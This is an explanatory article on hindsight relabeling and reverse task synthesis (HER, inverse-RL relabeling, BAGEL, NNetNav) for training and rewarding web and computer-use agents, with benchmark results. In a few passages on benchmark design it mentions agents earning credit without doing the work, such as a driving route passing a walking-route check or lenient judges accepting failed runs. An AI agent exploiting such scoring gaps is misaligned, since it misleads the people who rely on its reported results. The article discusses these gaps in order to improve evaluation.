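# Hindsight relabeling and reverse task synthesis for training and rewarding web and computer-use agents

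## Web agents, demonstrations and the missing reward

A web agent is a program in which a language model operates a website on someone's behalf. The model reads the page, clicks or types, reads the resulting page, and continues until the task is done. A computer-use agent works the same way on a whole desktop or phone. To train either kind, developers need examples of tasks done well and a signal that separates finished tasks from unfinished ones. Human annotators can supply both, but the work is slow and its cost grows with every new website.

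Hindsight relabeling and reverse task synthesis are closely related methods that remove the need for annotators. In both, an agent acts in the environment, and a language model then writes an instruction based on the record. Hindsight relabeling gives a finished run a new goal that the run achieved. Reverse task synthesis creates tasks from recorded interactions, and some methods then have an agent carry out those tasks in new runs.

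### How a language model operates a website

At each step the model receives an instruction (or goal) stating what the agent should achieve, an observation of the current page or screen, and a history, usually a list of the actions so far. It then outputs the next action. In *NNetNav*, an early relabeling method for browsers, Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave their agent each page as text, in the form of a tree of numbered page elements. An action is a short command, such as a click on element 1234, and the model typically writes a line of reasoning before it. Other agents work from screenshots and issue mouse movements and key presses.

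Take an imaginary online shop and the instruction "Put the cheapest blue mug in the cart."

1. The home page has a search box. The agent types "blue mug" into it and presses Enter.
2. A results page lists forty mugs in the shop's own order. The agent sorts them by price, lowest first.
3. The list reloads with a stoneware mug at nine dollars on top, available in white or blue. The agent clicks on it.
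4. The product page opens with white preselected. The agent clicks on blue.
5. The agent clicks "Add to cart", and the page that comes back shows a cart with one item in it.

The full record of a run, here six pages and five actions, is its trajectory. In the usual notation the agent is a policy π, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given everything the model has in front of it:

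$$\pi(a_t \mid g,\; o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1},\; o_t)$$

Here g is the instruction, and o and a are the observation and action at each step. The fourth step matters because an agent that skipped it would produce a trajectory almost identical to the good one, but the cart would hold a white mug.

### Demonstrations and rewards

A demonstration is an instruction paired with a trajectory that supposedly fulfils it. Developers mostly use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further to reproduce the recorded actions. Each step becomes one training example, so the mug run yields five. The model receives the instruction, the history and the current page, and learns to output the recorded action with its reasoning. Murty and colleagues got about 100,000 examples from about 10,000 demonstrations.

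The definition includes the word "supposedly" because a trajectory may not fulfil the instruction it is paired with. If the white-mug run enters the data under the blue-mug instruction, the model trains on an example in which it doesn't need to choose the right color. An accepted pair whose trajectory does not fulfil its instruction is a label error.

A reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey, use the standard definition from reinforcement learning: the environment returns a reward r after every action, and the agent's objective is to make the expected total as large as possible. For a run of T steps that total is

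$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r_t\Big]$$

where γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. Web tasks rarely come with a reward at every step. The common arrangement is a single verdict on the whole run, so that the good mug run earns 0, 0, 0, 0 and then 1, and the white-mug run earns nothing at all. That zero is correct, but it gives no clue that the search, the sorting and the choice of product were all fine and that the trouble lay in one missing click. A reward for single steps would locate the fault.

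Step-level signals take more work to build. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) used more than 67,000 human annotations to break more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Language models then checked each run against the subgoals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure and 83.4% on OSWorld, the older benchmark that checks only the end state.

An ordinary website supplies neither demonstrations nor rewards. An online shop's server may log that a visitor put a white mug in a cart, but not what the visitor wanted. The log therefore contains trajectories without instructions, and the server has no goal to score the visit against. Outside developers also cannot read the server's database.

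Benchmark builders get round this by writing the tasks and running the software themselves, and by writing code that checks the result. This takes a lot of work. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long desktop tasks, in-house annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, two people then independently solved each one, and the team ran several leading agents on every task to find gaps in the scoring. Such gaps are easy to leave. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the code checks only the waypoints, a driving route earns full credit.

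Nobody does this for every shop and forum on the web. One substitute is a judge, a model that scores whether a trajectory fulfils an instruction. Papers also call it a filter, an outcome reward model or a trajectory reward model. Developers can prompt an existing language model to act as the judge, or they can train a model on labeled examples to produce the score, which is then called a learned reward. Relabeled trajectories are attractive as the labeled examples because they take little work to produce.

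### Two orders of making data

Developers can generate demonstrations automatically in two ways. In instruction-first methods, a language model is given a site's landing page, sometimes with a description of an imagined user, and proposes a task. An agent then attempts the task, and a judge or a programmed check discards the failures. In interaction-first methods, an agent explores the site first, and a labeler then describes what the exploration achieved. The labeler is a language model that writes an instruction for a trajectory or a recorded step.

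Murty and colleagues argue for acting first, mainly because an instruction can be plausible without being feasible. An instruction is plausible if it suits the kind of site, as searching for clothes suits a clothes shop, and feasible if an agent can carry it out there. Their example is a request to delete the first post on a forum about the game Call of Duty. A language model may well propose this because deleting posts is normal on forums, but an account that neither wrote the post nor moderates the forum usually cannot do it. Similarly, an agent cannot put the cheapest blue mug in the cart if the shop stocks only white ones. An agent given such a task wastes its steps and produces nothing usable or, worse, something that a lenient judge accepts.

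They have two further complaints about writing the instruction first. A model that has seen only the landing page cannot write questions about anything deeper in the site. On a code-hosting site, for instance, it would not write a question about a specific contributor to a specific project, because it has seen neither name. The method also offers little control over task difficulty beyond prompting.

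*OSWorld 2.0* reports a related problem. When a language model proposed tasks for the benchmark, many of them assumed unrealistic input files, strung unrelated operations together or would have let an agent earn credit without doing the work. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore used the model only as a source of ideas. The tasks were meant for a very demanding test rather than for training, so the finding does not rule out instruction-first training sets, but it does suggest that a fluent task description is a weak guide to a good task.

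Acting first removes the feasibility problem because the task has already been done. Murty and colleagues call the resulting instruction feasible by definition, which holds as long as the labeler has read the trajectory correctly. In the white-mug run, the agent searched for blue mugs and opened a product that comes in blue, so a labeler working from a summary could easily write "blue". The procedure also doesn't ensure that anyone would want the goal. For example, an agent that wanders onto the shop's returns policy yields the instruction "Open the returns policy". And since the labeler writes each instruction to fit what happened, every pair is at least nominally a success, which is a problem for training a reward. In instruction-first data, the goals come from a model's idea of what users ask for, and there are many real failures.

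### What decides success on the benchmarks

Researchers compare agents by success rate, the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent completes, and give differences in percentage points. Benchmarks differ in who or what decides whether a task is complete.

MiniWoB++ is the oldest and simplest of the web-agent benchmarks in common use. It has roughly a hundred toy web pages, each with a small exercise such as picking a date or filling in a short form, and code in the page issues the reward. WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. Because the researchers control the servers, a script for each task can check the agent's answer or the state of the site.

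WebVoyager gives agents 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon and GitHub. One task asks for a blue iPhone 12 Pro in the cart. No script can inspect Amazon's servers, so a judge decides whether the agent succeeded. According to the *WebVoyager* leaderboard page kept by Steel.dev, a browser-infrastructure vendor, the original paper used GPT-4V as the judge and found that its verdicts agreed with human ones 85.3% of the time.

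AndroidWorld has 116 tasks on an emulated phone, and code reads the device's state afterwards. OSWorld does the same for desktop computers, with 369 tasks by the count in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Each task starts from a saved virtual machine state and ends with a script that examines the machine's final state and returns a reward, as *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) keeps the virtual machines but has longer tasks. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. Its scripts test about 27 checkpoints per task, and model judges account for 11.53% of the total score. It reports both the share of tasks completed in full and a partial score for checkpoints reached.

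Relabeling pipelines often use a language model to filter their own training data. When a language model also grades the benchmark, it may accept the same mistakes the filter let through. A gain on WebArena, which uses programmed checks, is therefore better evidence about a training method than an equal gain on WebVoyager, which uses a language model as the grader.

### Where the strongest agents stand

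Much of the research on relabeling used small open models, whose scores look poor beside those of current systems. Murty and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and raised its success rate on WebArena from 1.0% to 16.3%, which in 2024 put it ahead of zero-shot GPT-4. By May 2026, Steel.dev's WebArena leaderboard listed a model of similar size, A3-Qwen3.5-9B, at 42.1% and the leading systems above 70%. The early experiments can still show how much a given set of data improves a given model.

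The table compares early scores with the highest reported since. The highest OSWorld score comes from a press release by Intelligence Indeed (2026), a Chinese automation company, about its own product, Z-Agent. The latest OSWorld 2.0 score is Anthropic's own figure, as reported by the software vendor Vellum.

| Benchmark | Early score | Highest reported since | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 14.4% (GPT-4, 2023) | 74.3% (WebTactix, by May 2026) | Steel.dev |
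| WebVoyager | 59.1% (the benchmark's own agent, 2024) | 98.5% (Alumnium, by March 2026) | Steel.dev |
| OSWorld | about 12% (2024) | 90.2% (Z-Agent, July 2026) | Intelligence Indeed |
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks completed in full | 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026) | 41.7% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) | *OSWorld 2.0*; Vellum |

The best agents are close to the human score of 78.24% on WebArena and above the human score of 72.36% on OSWorld. Top scores on WebVoyager are near the maximum, although many come from runs that dropped outdated tasks or changed the judge. Scores still differ between models on harder sets of live web tasks. In June 2026, the vendor Browser Use, testing on its own set of 100 tasks, measured 80% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 12 points ahead of the runner-up. The run cost about $581.

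These scores measure whole systems, and the software around the model can matter as much as the model. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 676 Mac tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% with a framework that supplied ready-made procedures for common tasks, and 39.2% with only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The tables here compare a small model that reads page text and emits clicks with systems that have a good deal of such supporting software.

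The OSWorld 2.0 figures need the most care. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic altered some tasks and the grading for the Fable 5.1 run, and the 72.6% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score on a subset of the tasks. Results also depend on the setup. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 completed 39.6% of tasks in full, while Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark, measured 31.4%. By either measurement, the strongest agents leave more than half of these longer tasks unfinished. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November 2026) and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November), but Steel.dev's OSWorld 2.0 table includes neither.

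## Hindsight relabeling in reinforcement learning and its link to inverse reinforcement learning

The white-mug run gets no reward for the instruction to buy a blue mug, but it perfectly carries out the instruction "Put a white stoneware mug in the cart." Robotics researchers built a training method on this observation in 2017, well before anyone used it to train language models on websites. Their goals were positions and strings of bits, which a line of code can check. Goals written as sentences can't be checked this way, which causes many of the problems with relabeled web data.

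### Hindsight Experience Replay

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) introduces the problem with a toy game. The state is a row of n zeros and ones, each action flips one of them, and the agent has to reach a randomly chosen target row. The reward is −1 at every step until the row matches the target. When n is 40, there are about a trillion possible rows, so an untrained agent never gets any reward except −1 and has nothing to learn from.

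Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) gets a useful signal out of these failures:

1. Draw a goal g and a starting state, and let the agent act with g as its goal.
2. Store each step, together with g and its reward, in a replay buffer, the memory of past steps from which the agent trains.
3. Pick a new goal g′ that the run did reach. The simplest choice is its final state.
4. Store each step again with g′ in place of g, and compute the reward afresh.
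5. Train the agent on steps sampled from the buffer.

Suppose a four-bit run starts at 0000 with the target 1111. The agent flips the second bit, then the fourth, and stops at 0101. Both rewards are −1 under the original target. Relabeling the run with the target 0101 changes the second reward to 0, which gives the agent an example of a successful run.

This substitution is valid because flipping a bit has the same effect whatever the agent's goal. It also requires an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from steps taken by a different policy or toward a different goal. Such algorithms usually learn a Q-function, Q(s, a, g), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s when the goal is g.

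The new reward is exact because HER assumes two known functions. One is a test f that returns 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 if it doesn't. The other is a mapping m that takes any state and returns a goal which that state satisfies:

$$f_g(s)\in\{0,1\}, \qquad f_{m(s)}(s)=1 \ \text{ for every state } s$$

In the robot experiments, a goal is a target position for a box or a puck. The mapping reads the object's position from the simulator, and the test checks whether the object lies within a fixed distance of the goal, so label errors can't occur.

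Deep Q-learning solved the bit game with up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. Their baseline algorithm learned none of the three tasks without HER and nearly mastered all of them with it. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it with noise added to the observations.

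HER keeps the original failures as well as the relabeled successes. It performed best with four or eight new goals added per step, drawn from states that the run reached later. Beyond eight, performance fell because too little of the original data remained in the buffer. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020) also found, in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, that relabeling every sample often made learning worse than no relabeling, so they relabeled half. They suspect that the original goals act as hard negatives, meaning near-misses that show the agent what failure looks like. Training a reward only on relabeled successes loses that information.

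### Relabeling as inverse reinforcement learning

When goals are places, HER has an obvious new goal to assign, which is a place the agent reached. Other tasks are harder to relabel. A simulated walker that moves forward slowly with its torso high does partly well on many tasks that weigh speed against height differently, so it is less clear which task to assign. Eysenbach and colleagues infer which task an agent would most plausibly have been doing, given the run. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the same problem, since it infers a reward function from observed behavior.

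Let ψ stand for a task, p(ψ) for how common it is, and R(τ, ψ) for the return of trajectory τ on that task, meaning its total reward. The model assumes that an agent working on ψ produces high-return trajectories exponentially more often than low-return ones:

$$P(\tau\mid\psi)=\frac{D(\tau)\,\exp R(\tau,\psi)}{Z(\psi)}$$

D(τ) is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probability of each response that the environment gave to the agent's actions. Z(ψ), the partition function, scales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each task given the trajectory. D(τ) is the same for every task, so it cancels, which leaves

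$$q(\psi\mid\tau)\;\propto\;p(\psi)\,\exp\big(R(\tau,\psi)-\log Z(\psi)\big)$$

Eysenbach and colleagues derive the same formula by finding the assignment of tasks to a fixed set of trajectories that brings the data closest to what an ideal multi-task agent would produce.

The term log Z(ψ) is roughly the score that a good agent would get on the task. Subtracting it corrects for easy tasks and for generous reward scales. Take one trajectory and two equally common goals:

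| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the trajectory | 1 | 0.5 |
| log Z | 0.9 | −1 |
| Return minus log Z | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Exponential of that | 1.105 | 4.482 |
| Probability of the goal | 19.8% | 80.2% |

Based on return alone, goal A would be the more likely label, with a probability of 62%. But almost any competent run scores about 1 on A, while a return of 0.5 on B is exceptional. Without the correction for difficulty, a relabeling procedure would assign most trajectories to the easiest task.

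HER is the special case in which the reward is zero if the run ends in the goal state and minus infinity otherwise. The exponential is then zero for every goal except the state the run reached, which gets all the probability.

In one set of experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues discarded the task labels from about a thousand demonstrations per environment, inferred new labels with the formula, and trained a policy to copy the actions given the inferred task. This policy received much more reward than one trained on the same actions without tasks, which did no better than random. Web-agent pipelines do nearly the same thing, but use a language model to infer the tasks. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), published the same month, also relabels by approximate inverse reinforcement learning, choosing among randomly sampled candidate tasks.

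Both methods need a reward function for every candidate task, and a website has none. Still, the formula shows two things a labeler should consider besides whether its instruction is true of the trajectory. The prior p(ψ) favors goals that people actually have. The log Z term lowers the score of goals that any run would meet, such as "Open the shop's home page", which is true of every run in the mug shop. Nothing discourages a labeler from writing such an instruction if it is prompted only for one that fits the trajectory.

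### Lucky outcomes

HER can be biased in stochastic environments. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove this by adding one action to an arbitrary finite environment. The action moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there permanently. It is nearly useless for reaching any particular goal, but HER relabels whichever state the agent lands in as the goal, so the action looks like a perfect way to get there. They prove that HER overestimates the action's value for every goal and from every state in which the agent can still move, and in their experiments HER learned to choose it every time. They also prove that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments if every target state can be reached from every starting state.

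Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call the flaw survivorship bias and measure its size. Leaving out the dependence on the policy's own goal and on the time remaining, their result is

$$P(s'\mid s,a,g')=\frac{P(g'\mid s')}{P(g'\mid s,a)}\;P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The left side is how often action a leads to state s′ in data relabeled with goal g′, and the last factor is how often it really does. One of their examples has a short path to the target across a square that stops the robot 75% of the time. If every robot that gets across goes on to the target, and relabeling always uses the final state, the fraction is 1/0.25 = 4, and four times the true 25% is 100%. The crossing never fails in the data relabeled with the target as the goal, because each robot that got stuck is relabeled with the square where it stopped. HER learned to take the dangerous path and reached the target less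 often than ordinary Q-learning did.

According to Blier and Ollivier, OpenAI's *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) listed an unbiased version of HER among its requests for research. According to Schramm and colleagues, *ARCHER* (2018) gave relabeled and original goals different weights in training. Blier and Ollivier's own algorithms remove the bias without using HER, but their estimates are noisier. Schramm and colleagues instead correct HER. They train a second model to predict which goals the agent will later reach, mix in goals drawn at random, and use the predictions to reweight each sample so that the factor above cancels. The correction is exact only in the limit, and in practice they cap the weights to control noise. Performance was best with a fairly tight cap, which leaves some of the bias in place.

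The relabeling formula of Eysenbach and colleagues gives a lucky run and a reliable one the same labels if they have the same returns, because the environment's transition probabilities cancel out.

Training by supervised learning, as most web-agent work does, doesn't help either. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) analyzes policies trained to reproduce actions that led to a given outcome. In its simplest example, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others give random rewards. A policy trained this way fails even with unlimited data, because the random actions sometimes gave the desired reward too, and the training data includes those cases as equally good examples. Such policies are reliable only for goals that don't depend on the environment's randomness.

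Websites are mostly predictable, but stock runs out, search rankings shift and other users edit the same pages. For example, the shop might sell a limited-edition mug that is nearly always sold out, and one exploring agent might happen to click on it during a restock. The instruction "Put the limited-edition mug in the cart" accurately describes that run, but training on the pair teaches the agent that one click is enough. Many other runs found the mug sold out, which is evidence against this, but relabeling has given those runs other goals.

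### Goals written as sentences

HER's mapping from states to goals is trivial when a goal is a position, but nobody has such a mapping for English instructions. A single state can satisfy many instructions. For example, a robot holding a banana has lifted a banana and also lifted something yellow. Many other states, such as an arm halfway through a movement, satisfy no instruction that a person would give. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) therefore relabels only when the robot has interacted with an object.

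Early work could still check exactly whether a goal was met, because the environment's builders supplied the language. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a program that lists the sentences true of a given scene and a function that tests whether the scene satisfies a sentence. This amounts to HER with sentences instead of coordinates as goals.

*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) replaced the program with a learned labeler. Its agent moves through a 10-by-10 grid holding ten objects, each with a shade, size, color and type, and receives instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball." When it picks up the right object, the environment gives a reward, and the final state and instruction become a training pair for an instruction generator. Once the agent has collected 1,000 successes, the generator starts writing new instructions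 for failed runs, and those runs enter the replay buffer as successes. Plain deep Q-learning reached about 10% success after five million steps. With the generator, the agent nearly matched one that had a perfect labeler, although the generator's accuracy never exceeded 78%.

Cideron and colleagues also tested how well the method tolerates labeling errors. They took a perfect labeler and gave each attribute in its instructions a fixed probability of being swapped. At 50% per attribute, only about one instruction in sixteen is wholly correct, yet the agent still performed 80% as well as with perfect labels. This is partly because fewer than two attributes are enough, on average, to single out an object. The agent also still received true rewards for its original instructions. The generator can't produce some instructions that a person could, such as "Do not pick the red ball" or "Pick the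 red ball or the blue key."

Researchers had used instruction generators a little earlier to train agents that follow written directions through buildings. As Cideron and colleagues recount, Fried and colleagues (2018) trained a generator on human demonstrations and used it to write extra training data for the agent. Wang and colleagues (2019) rewarded the agent by comparing the instruction a generator produced for the agent's path with the one the agent had been given.

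Large pretrained models removed the need to train a labeler. Their use spread from robots to text. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) relabels a language model's outputs with instructions that they satisfy. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) has a language model write instructions for unsuccessful runs without a fixed list of goals. In robotics, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier language relabeling was mostly used to enlarge existing datasets. It instead uses relabeling within reinforcement learning, so that a robot can learn something from a run that made no progress on its assigned task.

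### When a model replaces the check

The clearest measurements of what a pretrained labeler's mistakes cost come from Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*. Their agent lived in a simulated house and could lift objects but didn't know their names. They collected about 10,000 runs under the instruction "Lift an object" and showed the last image of each to Flamingo, a vision-language model, with the question "What is this object?" The answer became the run's new instruction, and the agent then trained by imitation on the relabeled runs. Tested on ten named objects, the original agent lifted the right one 7.1% of the time. After training on exact labels from the simulator, it succeeded 97.9% of the time. Flamingo's labels gave results in between:

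| Prompt given to Flamingo | Labels with the right name | Agent's success, all labels | Agent's success, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54.7% | 64.4% | 66.1% |
| Question and 32 worked examples | 77.2% | 52.9% | 78.6% |

The more accurate labels produced the worse agent. Without examples, Flamingo often gave a name that was not on the list, such as "ping pong paddle" for the racket. Those labels did little harm because no test instruction used those words. With examples, it nearly always gave one of the ten names, and it guessed when it was unsure. If a run that lifted a car is labeled "Lift a plane", the agent learns something false about planes. Sumers and colleagues conclude that precision, the share of correct labels among those that name one of the ten objects, matters more than accuracy. In their regression, the effect of precision was nearly ten times that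 of accuracy, though they had only 40 data points from one kind of task. Discarding the half of the labels in which Flamingo had least confidence raised the second agent to 78.6%, well ahead of the first.

This result seems to conflict with the tolerance for noise that Cideron and colleagues found, but two differences between the experiments probably explain it. A swapped attribute leaves the rest of the instruction true, and the grid agent had real rewards to offset the bad labels, while Sumers and colleagues' agent had only the labels. Agents fine-tuned on relabeled web trajectories also have only the labels.

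Random swaps also do less harm than the systematic mistakes models make. When Sumers and colleagues asked Flamingo whether an object was food or a toy, it often called the simulated fruit a toy, or both, because the fruit was visibly fake. More runs would have repeated the mistake. A web labeler that regularly mistakes the search term for the product in the cart has the same problem.

HER's test function could also score any state against any goal, so it marked failures as reliably as successes. A labeler only writes an instruction for the run it has read, so scoring that run against any other instruction requires a separate judge.

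## Act first, then write the instruction: BAGEL and NNetNav

BAGEL (April 2024) and NNetNav (October 2024) each combine a labeler and a judge. Shikhar Murty and Christopher Manning of Stanford worked on both. BAGEL, a joint project with Google DeepMind, ran on toy web pages and a set of question-answering tools, and NNetNav applied the approach to real websites.

The argument for acting first is that a run contains information a language model could not have worked out beforehand. *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of date fields, which on some sites accept typed dates and on others require several clicks through a calendar. A model that has never used the site can't tell which kind it has from the instruction "Book a flight for 12 December". Once an agent has entered a date, the record of its run contains the actions that worked. A goal written from that record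 is therefore one the site allows, and the record includes a way to achieve it.

The simulated robot that Sumers and colleagues trained could lift objects but didn't know their names. Web agents have the opposite problem. They can easily name buttons and fields, which have text on them, but they have to explore a site to learn how it responds.

Instructions written from a completed run can also include details that no landing page shows. One NNetNav instruction is to edit a particular issue in a GitLab project so that it refers to version 2.1 of the web accessibility guidelines instead of 2.0. Another is to mark a 65-centimeter exercise ball as in stock in a shop's admin panel. A developer could show the model more pages before it proposes tasks, but collecting those pages already requires exploration.

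### BAGEL's round trips

Everything in this argument depends on a correct label, and a labeler reading an aimless run may have nothing sensible to write. BAGEL deals with both problems by passing each example back and forth between a labeler and an agent. The same language model, Google's PaLM 2, plays every part under a different prompt:

- The exploration policy chooses actions without any instruction. Its prompt asks it to discover diverse and interesting tasks that a person might give an agent.
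- The labeler receives the first page, the last page, the list of steps and a summary of what each step changed. It has to guess the instruction, and its prompt requires one to which every step contributes.
- The agent receives an instruction and tries to carry it out in a fresh run.
- The filter, which is BAGEL's judge, grades a pair from 1 to 5, reserving 5 for a perfectly accomplished task. The grade then becomes a yes or a no. For web tasks the filter receives the instruction and the first and last pages, but not the steps in between.

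The procedure starts with an exploration run, τ⁰, and alternates between two sampling steps:

$$g^t \sim p_{\text{label}}(g\mid\tau^t), \qquad \tau^{t+1}\sim p_{\text{agent}}(\tau\mid g^t)$$

The labeler writes an instruction for the current run, and the filter checks the pair. If the filter accepts the pair, BAGEL stores it as a demonstration and moves on to the next exploration run. If the filter rejects it, the agent attempts the instruction, which produces a new run for the labeler to describe. BAGEL drops an example after five rounds without an accepted pair.

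In the mug shop, an exploring agent might search for "blue mug", open the stoneware mug and put it in the cart with white still selected. The labeler reads the search term and writes "Put a blue stoneware mug in the cart." The filter compares this instruction with the final page, which shows a white mug, and rejects the pair. The agent then attempts the instruction and selects blue. The labeler describes the new run, probably in much the same words, and the filter accepts the pair, so the mistaken label has led to a correct demonstration of a better task.

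An infeasible instruction does little harm either. If the labeler asks for a green mug that the shop doesn't sell, the agent fails, and the labeler describes whatever the agent did instead. A wrong pair enters the data only if the labeler and the filter both make a mistake. The drawback is that BAGEL acts first only at the start. After one round trip, its trajectories come from an agent trying to follow an instruction, as in instruction-first methods.

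BAGEL can also start with an instruction that the model proposes after reading the first page. The rounds then proceed in the same way, so Murty and colleagues could test the choice of starting point separately from the effect of the rounds.

### How the rounds change the data

Let p_k(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ after k rounds. If the filter is left out, each round transforms the distribution like this:

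$$p_k(\tau)=\sum_{\tau',\,g'} p_{k-1}(\tau')\;p_{\text{label}}(g'\mid\tau')\;p_{\text{agent}}(\tau\mid g')$$

The sum runs over every earlier trajectory τ′ and every instruction g′ that the labeler might write for it. A trajectory becomes common if the agent tends to produce it when given instructions that the labeler tends to write. Murty and colleagues describe this as two soft constraints, that someone can express the trajectory as an instruction and that the agent can execute it in the environment.

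As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of exploration runs are purposeful and the rest are aimless. The labeler writes a clear instruction for 90% of purposeful runs and 60% of aimless ones. The agent produces a purposeful run from 70% of clear instructions and 10% of unclear ones. An aimless run then leads to a purposeful one with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, and a purposeful run leads to another with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64.

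| Rounds | Share of purposeful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 55% |
| Many | 56% |

Most of the improvement comes in the first round. Repeated rounds erase the starting distribution, so the final figure would be 56% even if every exploration run had been purposeful. This improves quality but reduces variety, because the data gradually come to reflect what the labeler tends to write and what the agent already does well. Stopping at the first accepted pair limits this drift.

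BAGEL's demonstrations did turn out lopsided. On a simulated inbox, starring an email was the most common task, although the data also included replies, forwards and deletions. Murty and colleagues expect more varied starting runs to help. The formula suggests that the rounds themselves may also narrow the data, but the reported experiments don't separate the two causes.

### What BAGEL's demonstrations were worth

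BAGEL put its demonstrations in the agent's prompt instead of training a model on them. For each test instruction, a retrieval model found the three demonstrations with the most similar instructions.

On MiniWoB++, Murty and colleagues began with 55 tasks and kept the ten hardest for the unaided agent. They collected 60 starting runs or 60 starting instructions and measured average reward, on a scale from 0 to 100, over 50 variations of each task. Without demonstrations the agent scored 46.8. The rest of the comparison varies the starting point and the rounds:

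| Starting point | Filter only, no round trips | Up to five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed instruction | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Exploration run | 53.0 | 61.0 |

Each score averages 500 episodes, so chance alone could move it by about two points. The starting point therefore made no measurable difference without round trips. Acting first scored higher only when round trips followed, and the eight points they added are the largest single effect in the table. BAGEL's best result thus supports combining exploration with repeated correction, but it is only weak evidence for labeling exploration runs without correcting them.

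The largest improvements, about 20 points, were on picking a date, using an autocomplete box and playing tic-tac-toe. On the date task, the average number of actions the page rejected fell from 1.3 to 0.1, which is consistent with the date-field argument about the knowledge a run should supply. The filter let some wrong pairs through, and removing them by hand added another seven points. Flight booking, with runs of 8 to 20 steps, improved only from 5% to 15%.

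The second test was ToolQA, a benchmark whose questions require an agent to chain together tools such as databases, text search and a calculator. BAGEL sampled 200 starting runs or instructions. The F1 score, which measures overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, rose from 40.9 to 42.2. The best variant, which started from proposed instructions rather than exploration, gained slightly more than two points. A plausible reason is that ToolQA's tools come with descriptions, so a model can guess their uses before trying them, whereas acting first helps more when the first screen reveals little.

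### NNetNav's search through a website

MiniWoB++ pages are small, and BAGEL capped every run at 15 steps, so an agent clicking around had a fair chance of achieving something. Real sites are much larger. With 20 sensible choices on each page, there are 160,000 possible four-step runs and about ten trillion ten-step runs, and most of them accomplish nothing that anyone would ask for. NNetNav argues that BAGEL would scale poorly to real sites because it has no way to steer its exploration.

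Their solution uses the fact that long instructions usually contain shorter ones. *An Open-Source AI Agent for Doing Tasks on the Web* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the example of a run that first amounts to "Search for flights from SFO", then to a search for flights from San Francisco to Boston, and finally to booking the cheapest one. If a run is heading toward a sensible task, a labeler should be able to describe what it has achieved along the way. If no description fits after a few steps, the run probably won't lead to a sensible task, and continuing it wastes computation.

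NNetNav turns this into a procedure:

1. The exploring agent receives a website and a persona, a short description of a person whose task it should simulate. One persona was an investor who is active in an investing forum. In the team's smaller experiments, each WebArena site had 16 personas.
2. The agent acts without an instruction, for at least four steps and at most 40.
3. After each action, a language model compares the page before and after and writes one or two sentences about what changed. These summaries stand in for the pages from here on.
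4. After every fourth step, a labeler reads the summaries and guesses the instruction that the run so far fulfils.
5. A judge reads the same summaries and grades the run against that instruction from 1 to 5. A 5 means no errors, and a 4 means minor errors or a task more than 70% done.
6. If the grade is too low, NNetNav ends the run, which it calls pruning. Otherwise it keeps the instruction and the steps so far as a demonstration and lets the agent continue.

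A single long run can thus yield several demonstrations, each containing the one before. Suppose an agent in the mug shop searches for blue mugs, sorts them by price, opens the cheapest and selects blue. At the first check, the labeler might write "Find the cheapest blue mug." If the agent then puts the mug in the cart and opens the delivery page, a later check would produce a longer instruction. If the agent only opened and closed two menus, the labeler would have nothing to describe, and NNetNav would stop the run at the first check.

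A judge normally measures whether an agent followed its instruction. NNetNav's judge instead grades a run against an instruction that the labeler wrote afterward to fit that run, so a low grade mostly means that no good instruction fits. The labeler and the judge also read the same summaries, so if a summary wrongly states that the agent selected blue, both will treat that as true.

NNetNav needs no human demonstrations, but its prompts contain some human knowledge about what a typical request looks like. On websites, the labeler receives four sample instructions, including one that asks for the price of Apple AirPods and one that asks to add five items to a cart.

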